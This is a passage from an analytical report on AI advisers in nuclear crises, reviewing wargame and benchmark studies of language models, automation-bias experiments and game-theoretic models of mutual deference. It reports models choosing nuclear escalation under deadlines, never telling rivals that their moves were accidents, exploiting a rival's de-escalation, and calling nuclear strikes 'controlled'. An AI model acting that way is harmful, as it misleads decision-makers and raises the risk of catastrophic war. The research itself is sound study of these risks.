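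Even 81% is a high share of games, but the games were long, with the two sides together making about 31 choices in an average game. Leaving out the last turn of each game, Payne counts only 28 turns on which a model chose an action of 450 or higher. Those turns make the minimum share about 4% of the roughly 650 choices the models made. If both sides had also chosen such an action on the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11%. A small risk per decision adds up over a long crisis. If each choice had an independent 5% chance of reaching 450, about 80% of games would include at least one such choice.

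### Deadlines and false warnings

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the one holding more territory won. The deadlines mainly affected GPT-5.2. It took an action scored 450 or higher on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. The median of its highest actions rose from 175 to 900. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude and Gemini hardly changed, with Claude's average action going from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

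Payne wrote deadlines into only some scenarios, including those about regime survival and an imminent nuclear attack. He concedes that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but he thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause. A dispute over mineral deposits gives him some support. Nobody's survival was at stake, yet GPT-5.2 fired a tactical nuclear weapon on the last turn because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The stakes probably mattered too, since GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 to 725 in the mineral dispute and at 950 to 1000 when the briefing described an imminent attack.

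Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is usually restrained because human raters rewarded harmless answers during its training, and that such training makes escalation harder to trigger but doesn't rule it out. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, a government that tested an adviser in calm exercises with no deadline could badly misjudge how it would behave just before an ultimatum expired.

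The First Strike scenario comes closest to the hypothetical crisis between the two neighbours. Payne told each side that its rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Both sides received this briefing before either had moved, so both warnings were false at the start. The briefing also said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". In terms of the strike threshold, L1 is small, L2 is enormous and p is close to 1. A model that takes all this as true ought to strike, so a strike would mainly show that the model treated the briefing as true.

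Claude didn't accept all of the intelligence as true. In a game against Gemini, it pointed out that the intelligence was of only moderate confidence, with significant gaps, and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return to pre-crisis positions. Three turns later, it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike. A leader would want this kind of doubt from an adviser. But when Gemini then backed off, Claude took advantage by increasing pressure step by step until it won.

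Gemini launched its all-out attack in the same scenario, on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2, on the grounds that the time for preemptive action was running out. By its own account, GPT-5.2 had already used nuclear weapons by then. Gemini's attack was therefore a preemptive strike on cities during a nuclear war rather than the first use of nuclear weapons.

Payne also compared each model's predictions with what its rival did next. Gemini overestimated the rival's next action by 55 points on average, GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude's errors averaged close to zero. An adviser with Gemini's bias would tend to raise false alarms, and one with GPT-5.2's bias would tend to miss attacks. These averages cover moves of every kind, so they can't be used as values for f and h, but these studies offer no closer measurement of either.

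Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their rivals, but none of them did, and the rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

### Models as advisers to named states

In Payne's simulations, the models made the decisions themselves, and no lives were at stake. He suggests that they may have used nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. An AI adviser lacks that fear too, but the leader it advises feels it and can refuse the advice. Payne studies the models partly because they may eventually help select targets and assess escalation, and partly to explore how crises develop.

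The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is closer to advice, since it asks models to recommend an action to a named state. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, used 76 short scenarios about escalation, with each of the nine nuclear-armed states as the decision-maker. The models chose from five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers tested eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each model answered every question five times. With another 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, this came to about 380,000 answers.

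Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of a model's answers on escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%). Claude never recommended nuclear use. The rates for nuclear use don't separate first use from retaliation, so the rate for a nuclear first strike might be lower.

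Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached 450 or higher in every one of Payne's games where it had a deadline, but it almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. In the benchmark, the model answers a single question, with no score to win, no opponent who has just escalated and no next turn. How leaders would use a real adviser determines which study is the better guide to its behavior. The benchmark is closer to an officer asking for options once, while the game is closer to a staff consulting the same system every hour for two weeks and giving it the rival's latest moves.

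For a leader who defers to AI advice, the benchmark's most troubling result is how often a model gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers were all the same for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asks once and acts on the answer may be acting partly on chance. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but matching answers wouldn't prove that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

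The advice also changed with the country. Averaged across the models, threats and use made up 31% of the answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Two rivals could therefore put the same question to the same model and get different advice. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because some states, such as Pakistan, really do threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and advice may reasonably reflect that. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

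The same research group had found a different pattern a year earlier. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, whereas in the 2026 study the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations. Both results can be right, because the earlier escalation questions covered attacks, blockades, clashes and declarations of war, not nuclear weapons specifically. Together, though, they are a reason not to conclude that models generally favour force for any particular country.

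Alarming wording had a smaller effect than the choice of country. The 2026 study added sentences to some questions saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These additions raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. The result for GPT-5.2 is consistent with its behavior under deadlines in Payne's study, though the effect here is far weaker. The language of the question may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by R. Touchent that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

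In separate questions about preventive action, the models chose how strongly a state should intervene against another's nuclear programme. Every model chose the middle option most of the time. DeepSeek chose the strongest option more often than any other model, in 9% of its answers, and Claude almost never chose it.

Multiple-choice answers leave out much of what an adviser could offer. Jensen and colleagues reran some of the questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. When they chose it, across all subjects, they tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. No listed option was to ask for more information, which may be the best advice for a leader with a doubtful warning. The study also has no human answers for comparison, and the researchers explain that experts disagree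 so sharply on such questions that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group.

### Which facts move a model towards war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts in a briefing make a model more willing to intervene. He described five possible interventions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). He varied seven facts in each description, including the chance of victory, the expected deaths and the level of support at home, and ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times. The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

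High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. The drawbacks of war had smaller effects: universal condemnation abroad lowered the score by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, a severe economic shock by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6. The average score ranged from 10 to 84, depending on the combination of facts.

None of the seven facts was the probability of being attacked, so the experiment can't show how a warning would affect the model's recommendation. It does show how much a recommendation can change because of facts that have no bearing on the rival's intentions. Two leaders with the same warning might get different advice because one is more popular at home.

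Chupilkin's "preemptive war" scenario is really about preventive war, because the rival may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction but nobody expects it to attack soon. The scenario scored 32.7 on average, slightly below the overall figure. Telling the model that its window of opportunity was about to close added less than 3 points. This could be reassuring, because fear of a closing window is a classic motive for preventive war. However, in a different scenario, about a neighbour drifting towards a rival alliance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores 19 points higher when the window was closing.

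Chupilkin ran that second scenario on five models, and their averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He still calls the results "remarkably consistent", because broadly the same facts affected most of the models' scores. Claude's score, however, fell when victory was more likely, and he suspects that the model struggled with the scenario. GPT-4o-mini's highest average, 43.4, came from a scenario about defending an ally. That result is hard to interpret because every scenario ended by asking whether to invade Country B, which in this one is the ally.

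Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most warlike model in this experiment, but in the CSIS benchmark of the same year, it and GPT-4o recommended significantly less escalation than Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model. How aggressive a model is compared with others may therefore change with the test, and it may also change with an update. By October 2026, developers had released newer models than any of these. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested, and Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested soon and perhaps to behave differently. He also warns that 21 games are too few to provide robust statistics for every finding.

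### Models compared with people

Few of these studies compare the models with the human judgement they might replace. Lamparth's does, and later writers report its result with different degrees of confidence. Payne writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the human players, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, found a smaller gap. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus the materials from four exercises that American universities had already run with groups of students. The exercises covered the Middle East; the United States, China and Taiwan; the Arctic; and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, players chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu for each country or organisation. Each action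 had a severity rating on a six-level scale.

In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students were in the middle of the range. On this evidence, the models chose differently from people but were not consistently more forceful. The students weren't national leaders, and like the models, they faced no real danger.

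The rise in severity from the first round to the second is weaker evidence of escalation than it looks. The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, but the models had to give their decisions for both rounds in a single reply, so they weren't reacting to anything a rival had done. The wildfire exercise also had only one round, so its 18 decisions count only towards the first. Including them may make the first round look milder than it was in the three geopolitical exercises.

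Solopova and colleagues also studied the models' reasons for their recommendations. About a third of the explanations relied mainly on strategic stability and de-escalation, and openly adversarial reasoning was rare. The researchers interpret this as a "stabilizing and risk-averse" outlook. But they used another language model to sort the explanations, and their category for stability also covers deterrence and signals to adversaries. A model can also justify a severe action in the language of stability. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 similarly called a series of nuclear strikes "controlled". A leader who judged the advice by its tone could mistake a dangerous recommendation for a careful one.

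In a Taiwan wargame at George Mason University, the AI's advice was more defensive than the human team's decisions, contrary to the findings of the 2024 papers. Jensen and colleagues likewise cited a study in 2025 in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation in a wargame. The George Mason game alone can't show whether the caution came from the model, the scenario or an unusually bold team. Unlike Payne's tournament, it resembled the hypothetical crisis in that people received the AI's advice but made the decisions themselves. They evidently didn't follow the advice fully, and would have acted more defensively if they had.

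## How readily people accept a machine's recommendation

A false alarm from an AI adviser can start a war only if someone acts on it. On a night when no attack is coming, the chance that a leader strikes on unchecked advice is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the deference rate, or f × d. The human team in the George Mason game followed only part of the AI's cautious advice, so d can be less than 1. Experiments on automated advice provide some measurements of deference, but most tested people with far less power than a head of government on far simpler tasks.

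### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is accurate enough to use. Since both terms depend on accuracy, a leader could defer to an adviser without bias if the adviser were more reliable than anything the leader could add. But nobody knows the accuracy of war warnings well enough to say how much trust in them is too much.

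Kahn and colleagues describe two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example when a leader orders a strike because of a false warning. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An officer might miss a real attack because the screen stayed blank, or an analyst might fail to notice that the rival's dispersal was defensive because the software hadn't flagged it.

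Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is likely because people stop checking when they almost never find a mistake. Kahn and colleagues add that current AI systems often produce plausible falsehoods, which are harder to notice than obvious failures.

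Suppose engineers halve the false-alarm rate, f, from 2% to 1%, and the better record raises d, the chance that people act on an alarm without checking it, from 30% to 80%. The chance of an unchecked strike on a quiet night, f × d, then rises from 0.6% to 0.8%. Halving the false-alarm rate makes such strikes rarer only if d less than doubles.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden.

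After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random. In a ninth condition, participants received no recommendation and kept their first answer.

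Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing.

People's willingness to switch in response to AI advice first rose and then fell as their familiarity with AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn built an index of people's knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. A head of government who has had a few briefings and uses a chatbot might well be near the peak. But the changes are modest, and the fall at the top is based on few people, since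 three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1.

Switching isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen when a trained adviser disagrees. Participants with perfect practice scores still switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong and then received AI advice.

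Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought future officers might rely on machines because modern war demands speed, or might be more careful because of their training.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
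| Switched after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched after advice (comparison of treatments) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives switching rates on two scales without reconciling them. On both, the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public. The paper reports treatment effects only on the lower scale, where cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to how often the cadets switched.

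The most useful figures for estimating d are the shares who followed wrong advice when they received it, 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public. Even these are probably too low, because advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they did as well in the test rounds, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. These estimates are rough because only the test rounds had time limits.

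The figures for algorithm aversion are less useful. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, but they seem to have also counted people who already had the right answer and kept it. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those, or 89%, as aversion. If the cadets' first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, the advice matched their answers in most of these rounds and there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own first answer.

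The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing. It remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The researchers suspect that military education explains it, but they can't prove that. About 45% of the invited cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned the other way. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

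Both experiments also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A leader who hears the AI's assessment first has no earlier judgement to defend, so may defer to it more in a crisis than the participants did.

### Officers and decisions about force

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, which varied in precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, regulation and other features.

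Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 when the technology was most precise and 0.59 when it was least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust dropped to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Trust was about the same whether the other country using the technology was an adversary or an ally.

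Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. Officers did trust some systems more than others, but a trust rating doesn't show whether an officer would act on a particular recommendation. The survey also covered technology for strikes, intelligence, communications and protection, not advice on whether to start a war. Lushenko expects attitudes to carry over from the battlefield to the war room, and suggests that anyone who doubts this could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He acknowledges that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

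People may also misjudge how much advice has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, participants faced a military moral dilemma and received advice from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that a machine could understand morality. None mentioned following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as saving more lives. Those reasons might show independent judgement, or participants might have come up with them afterwards to justify a choice the robot had influenced.

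*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports more worrying behaviour in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants judged twelve times whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians. Each time, they then heard an AI agent's opinion and decided whether to keep their judgement and whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants reversed their judgements when the agent disagreed, not knowing that its opinions were random.

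The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting. Still, its ambiguity makes it a closer match than the easier aircraft rounds to judging a warning about a rival's intentions. A leader cannot look up what a rival government is about to do, the way a careful person could check an aircraft's tail against a guide.

Wargames have put more experienced people into a crisis, but mostly to answer other questions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 107 national-security experts with those of language models, but didn't test whether the experts would take a model's advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used players with at least ten years of national-security experience and varied how much they knew about the rival's AI. *Play to prevent* (2025), a European Leadership Network commentary, calls for experimental wargames on nuclear crises but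 says they are difficult because the AI systems of interest are secret or don't exist yet. None of these publications reports how often officials accept a machine's recommendation to strike first.

### How organisations shape trust in machines

Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias, citing the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew they say rejected the Aegis system's correct output. But the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner it shot down climbing, while crew members reported it descending. The crew seem to have misread the system in the middle of a sea fight rather than distrusted it. If so, the *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion, though it still shows that correct data can fail to prevent an attack.

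The *Vincennes* case also points to a danger that d leaves out, because d covers only recommendations to strike. A leader who already expects an attack might ignore an AI adviser's correct report that none is coming, and strike anyway. Scepticism towards machines therefore helps prevent war only when the machine recommends a strike.

Two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people, involved the opposite problem, over-reliance on automation. Horowitz and Kahn report that the system's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft both failed, and that crews were used to leaving it on its automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats over-reliance as a problem of organisations as well as individuals. A sceptical operator can't do much if standing procedure is to let the machine proceed.

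Accounts of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, disagree about how far its operators deferred to it. Early reports said they had only seconds to approve a strike. If that is right, they had almost no room for judgement. Kahn and colleagues doubt those reports in their cadet paper. Citing a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required under their rules of engagement. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because they can't see how analysts reviewed each target.

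The second account is not necessarily more reassuring. Suppose commanders approve all targets above a minimum score, and an analyst's job is to confirm that each score is high enough. The analyst could do this carefully and without any automation bias, yet nobody would have judged independently whether the person was a combatant. The commanders would have exercised their judgement only once, when they chose the minimum score. A government could do the same with warnings of attack by deciding in peacetime that a certain score justifies a strike. In a crisis, d would then be close to 1, however sceptical of AI the leader was.

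Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's bias from procedures that require too much trust, and they hold senior commanders responsible for those procedures. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that outdated or corrupted data can feed directly into decisions to use force even when a human is formally in control.

### Heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, not "elites working in the White House". They also cite research suggesting that elites often think much as the public does. Their defence works for aircraft recognition but is much weaker for a president's decision to strike first. They also mention that people tend to grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. If that holds for war, leaders' d would be lower than the experiments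 suggest.

Time pressure probably raises d. Horowitz and Kahn treat this effect as well established by earlier research, and in their own rounds with AI advice, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often when the task was harder and they had less time. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. A leader also has minutes or hours rather than seven seconds, which may be enough to ask for a second source but perhaps not to find out how the AI reached its conclusion.

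The participants in the aircraft experiments decided alone, but a leader normally decides with advisers. Advisers might catch a mistake if they don't all depend on the same analysis. Suppose each of four advisers has a 50% chance of challenging a false warning. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them challenges it is about 6%. If all four have read the same AI summary and are misled by the same error, that chance could be close to 50%.

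Officials may also trust an AI adviser because their leader does. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others trusting it, and that commanders set the habits of those below them. If a president openly relies on the system, a cabinet official might need some courage to question it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams to study how organisations affect reliance on AI.

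A leader could be blamed for ignoring a warning or for acting on one. A leader who ignores a correct warning will have to explain why, probably with the warning on record, while one who strikes on a false warning can at least blame the adviser. Erskine and Miller worry that people mistake language models' fluent answers for reasoned judgement, and that leaders may then treat the machine as responsible and let themselves "off the moral hook".

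On the other hand, Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. This would favour waiting. But the effect may be weaker when a leader has overruled a warning, since that looks like a decision rather than a failure to act. Lushenko expects that leaders could lose their jobs if they lost a war fought on a machine's recommendation. He also found that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it somewhat more, though the statistical evidence is weak. He suggests that political approval could shield commanders from blame. If so, politicians might be relying on the military's confidence in the system while the military relied on the politicians' approval.

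Staff first decide what reaches the leader. They may dismiss a false warning, as Petrov and the NORAD officers did. They may also rewrite the AI's output as an ordinary intelligence assessment, so that a leader who distrusts AI never learns that a machine produced it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has been trying out generative AI in planning and command exercises, although its effect on human thinking and decisions remains "unexplored".

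If staff filter an adviser's warnings well, a leader has good reason to defer to those that get through. Suppose the adviser has a hit rate (h) of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate (f) of 0.1, and the prior probability of attack is 0.05. An unfiltered warning then means a 34% chance of attack. If staff stop nine out of ten false alarms and pass on 95% of the true ones, a warning that reaches the leader means an 83% chance. But staff might forward everything because they expect the leader to judge the warnings, while the leader assumes the staff have already checked them. The leader would then think the chance of attack was 83% when it was still 34%, and with a strike threshold of 0.6 would start a war that the correct figure would have ruled out.

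The aircraft experiments suggest a d of about 0.1 for people like the cadets and between 0.2 and 0.35 for members of the public. There is no good reason to apply these numbers to heads of government, because that would mean assuming that dropping a correct answer about an aircraft is much like launching a war on unchecked advice. The effects of the differences in stakes, time, the presence of others, blame and staff work have not been measured. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* concludes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that wargames and exercises are "crucial, yet insufficient".

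The evidence therefore does not support any particular range of d for heads of government, so calculations should cover values from near 0 to near 1. The value may also vary for a single leader. The same president might dismiss a recommendation to strike in a quiet month but accept it at once when everyone in the room already expects an attack.

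## What changes when both sides defer

The calculations so far hold the rival's intentions fixed. In a crisis, though, each government knows that the other is also deciding whether to strike, perhaps with its own AI adviser. If the rival's leader also defers to an adviser, either side could strike by mistake. The first leader then has more reason to take warnings seriously, because the rival might attack without having planned to.

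### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether a small chance of attack could grow simply because each side fears what the other fears. In the later book chapter version, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to, and the householder may shoot because he can see why the burglar would.

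Schelling found that these fears don't feed on each other without limit when both players are fully rational. He gave each side a known chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or accident. On his scale, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking without reason, each still does better by waiting. Each also knows that the other can work this out, so the fear grows no further and the only risk of war is from madness or accident. If the chance exceeds 50% for either side, its rival does better by attacking, so both attack and war is certain.

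The result is different if fear changes how likely a player is to attack by mistake. A frightened householder is more likely to fire accidentally, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened himself, and so on. Schelling described a similar effect with warning systems, which can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A government that is more afraid of an attack will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack because of a seagull. Its rival then has more to fear and demands less evidence too.

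Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that each government would accept a false-alarm rate of 1% if its rival never attacked by mistake, and that every false alarm leads to a strike. If each adds half a percentage point to its own rate for every percentage point of risk from the other's mistakes, both end up at 2%. If each adds 0.9 of a point, both end up at 10%, and if each adds a full point, the rates never settle. (These numbers are illustrative, and Schelling's own model is more complicated. In it, the effect can even reverse if the rival's system also gets better at detecting attacks, since a mistaken attack is then less likely to achieve surprise.)

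When the process does settle, both sides are worse off than if both had chosen less sensitive systems. Schelling found that if two states had to have identical warning systems, and each had the same small chance of launching a deliberate attack, they would do best with none at all. He saw little hope of enforcing an agreement on sensitivity, because neither side can observe how long the other would wait to be sure.

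No one in this model dismisses a false alarm as Petrov did, so every false alarm provokes an attack and d is 1. With an AI adviser, frightened officials could lower the amount of evidence the adviser needs, which would raise f, and a frightened leader could stop checking its advice, which would raise d. The rival can't observe either change directly.

### Two deferential neighbours

In the earlier example of a quiet night, the prior is 0.001, the hit rate (h) is 0.99 and the false-alarm rate (f) is 0.01, so a warning means a 9% chance of attack. Suppose both neighbours have such an adviser, and each leader defers to a recommendation to strike half the time (d = 0.5) and otherwise waits. Suppose also that the advisers make their mistakes independently, and that each would detect a mistaken attack as reliably as a planned one. All these numbers are illustrative.

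On a night when neither side plans to attack, each deferential leader has a 0.5% chance of striking by mistake (f × d). The chance of at least one mistaken strike is therefore 0.5% if one leader defers and about 1% if both do. Over a thirty-night crisis, the risk is about 14% with one deferential leader and 26% with two. So far, mutual deference is roughly twice as dangerous as one-sided deference because two leaders could make the mistake instead of one.

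The leaders begin to affect each other when each knows how the other decides. A leader with a deferential rival should allow for both a planned attack (0.1%) and a strike on a false alarm (0.5%). This raises the prior probability of attack from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and the probability after a warning is now about 37%. If the rival always acts on warnings, the prior is about 1.1% and the probability after a warning is about 52%. The leader's own adviser is as accurate as before, so these probabilities are higher only because the rival is more likely to attack.

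With the strike threshold of 0.6 used earlier, a leader who weighs the warning would still wait whether the chance of attack was 37% or 52%. Suppose instead that both leaders have a threshold of 0.3. If neither deferred, the chance of attack after a warning would be 9%, and both would wait. If each defers half the time, the rival's deference raises that chance to 37%, so leaders also decide to strike when they judge the warning for themselves. Every warning then leads to a strike, which raises the chance of attack after a warning to 52% and doubles the risk that at least one side strikes by mistake to about 2% a night.

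For any threshold between 9% and 52%, it is self-consistent for both leaders to wait after a warning or for both to strike. If each expects the other to wait, a warning implies a 9% chance of attack, so waiting is the better choice. If each expects the other to strike on warning, that chance rises to 52% and striking becomes the better choice. Both states fare much worse when both strike on warnings. With L1 at 30 and L2 at 100, each state's expected loss is then about 0.63 a night, compared with 0.1 if both wait.

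Schelling assumed that sensible leaders would wait when both can see that peace is the best outcome for both, but he admitted that this was questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. Waiting also depends on what each leader believes about the other. A leader who wrongly thinks that the rival acts on every warning will also calculate 52%, and may start a war that the rival would not have started. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of AI neutralising a state's nuclear deterrent might make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified.

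The 37% is probably too high, because a planned attack may take days to prepare, while a mistaken one might begin minutes after a false alarm and give the other side's adviser much less to detect. If the adviser detected only half of mistaken attacks, the figure would be about 26%. The calculation also leaves out what happens when one leader prepares a mistaken strike and the other's adviser detects it. That second warning is true, so the second leader would be preempting a real attack, and both sides would have acted on what looked like self-defence.

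Better advisers would raise fewer false alarms, but leaders would have more reason to act on them. If both advisers had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, and both leaders always struck on warnings, the risk of a mistaken strike would fall from about 2% a night to 0.2%. But each warning would then mean a 66% chance of attack, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so even a fairly patient leader would have reason to strike.

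### When both advisers make the same mistake

Two advisers might not err independently. In the extreme case, they share every false alarm, so both leaders receive a false warning on the same 1% of quiet nights. If each leader defers half the time, independently of the other, there is a 75% chance on such a night that at least one strikes. The overall risk of a mistaken strike is then about 0.75% a night, lower than the 1% for independent errors because the two leaders' mistakes more often fall on the same night.

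A warning becomes stronger evidence of an attack, though. Over 100,000 nights, each adviser warns on 99 of the 100 nights when the rival plans an attack and on 999 others. The rival receives the same false warning on those 999 nights and acts on it about half the time. It therefore attacks on about 599 of the 1,098 nights with a warning, or about 55%. If it always acted on warnings, the figure would be 100%, because every false warning would lead to an attack. A careful leader with a threshold of 0.6 should strike once the rival's d exceeds about 0.56.

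| Situation (illustrative) | Mistaken strike by at least one side, per quiet night | Chance that the rival attacks, given a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither leader defers | 0% | 9% |
| Only the rival defers, d = 0.5 | 0.5% | 37% |
| Both defer, d = 0.5, independent errors | 1.0% | 37% |
| Both defer, d = 1, independent errors | 2.0% | 52% |
| Both defer, d = 0.5, all false alarms shared | 0.75% | 55% |
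| Both defer, d = 1, all false alarms shared | 1.0% | 100% |

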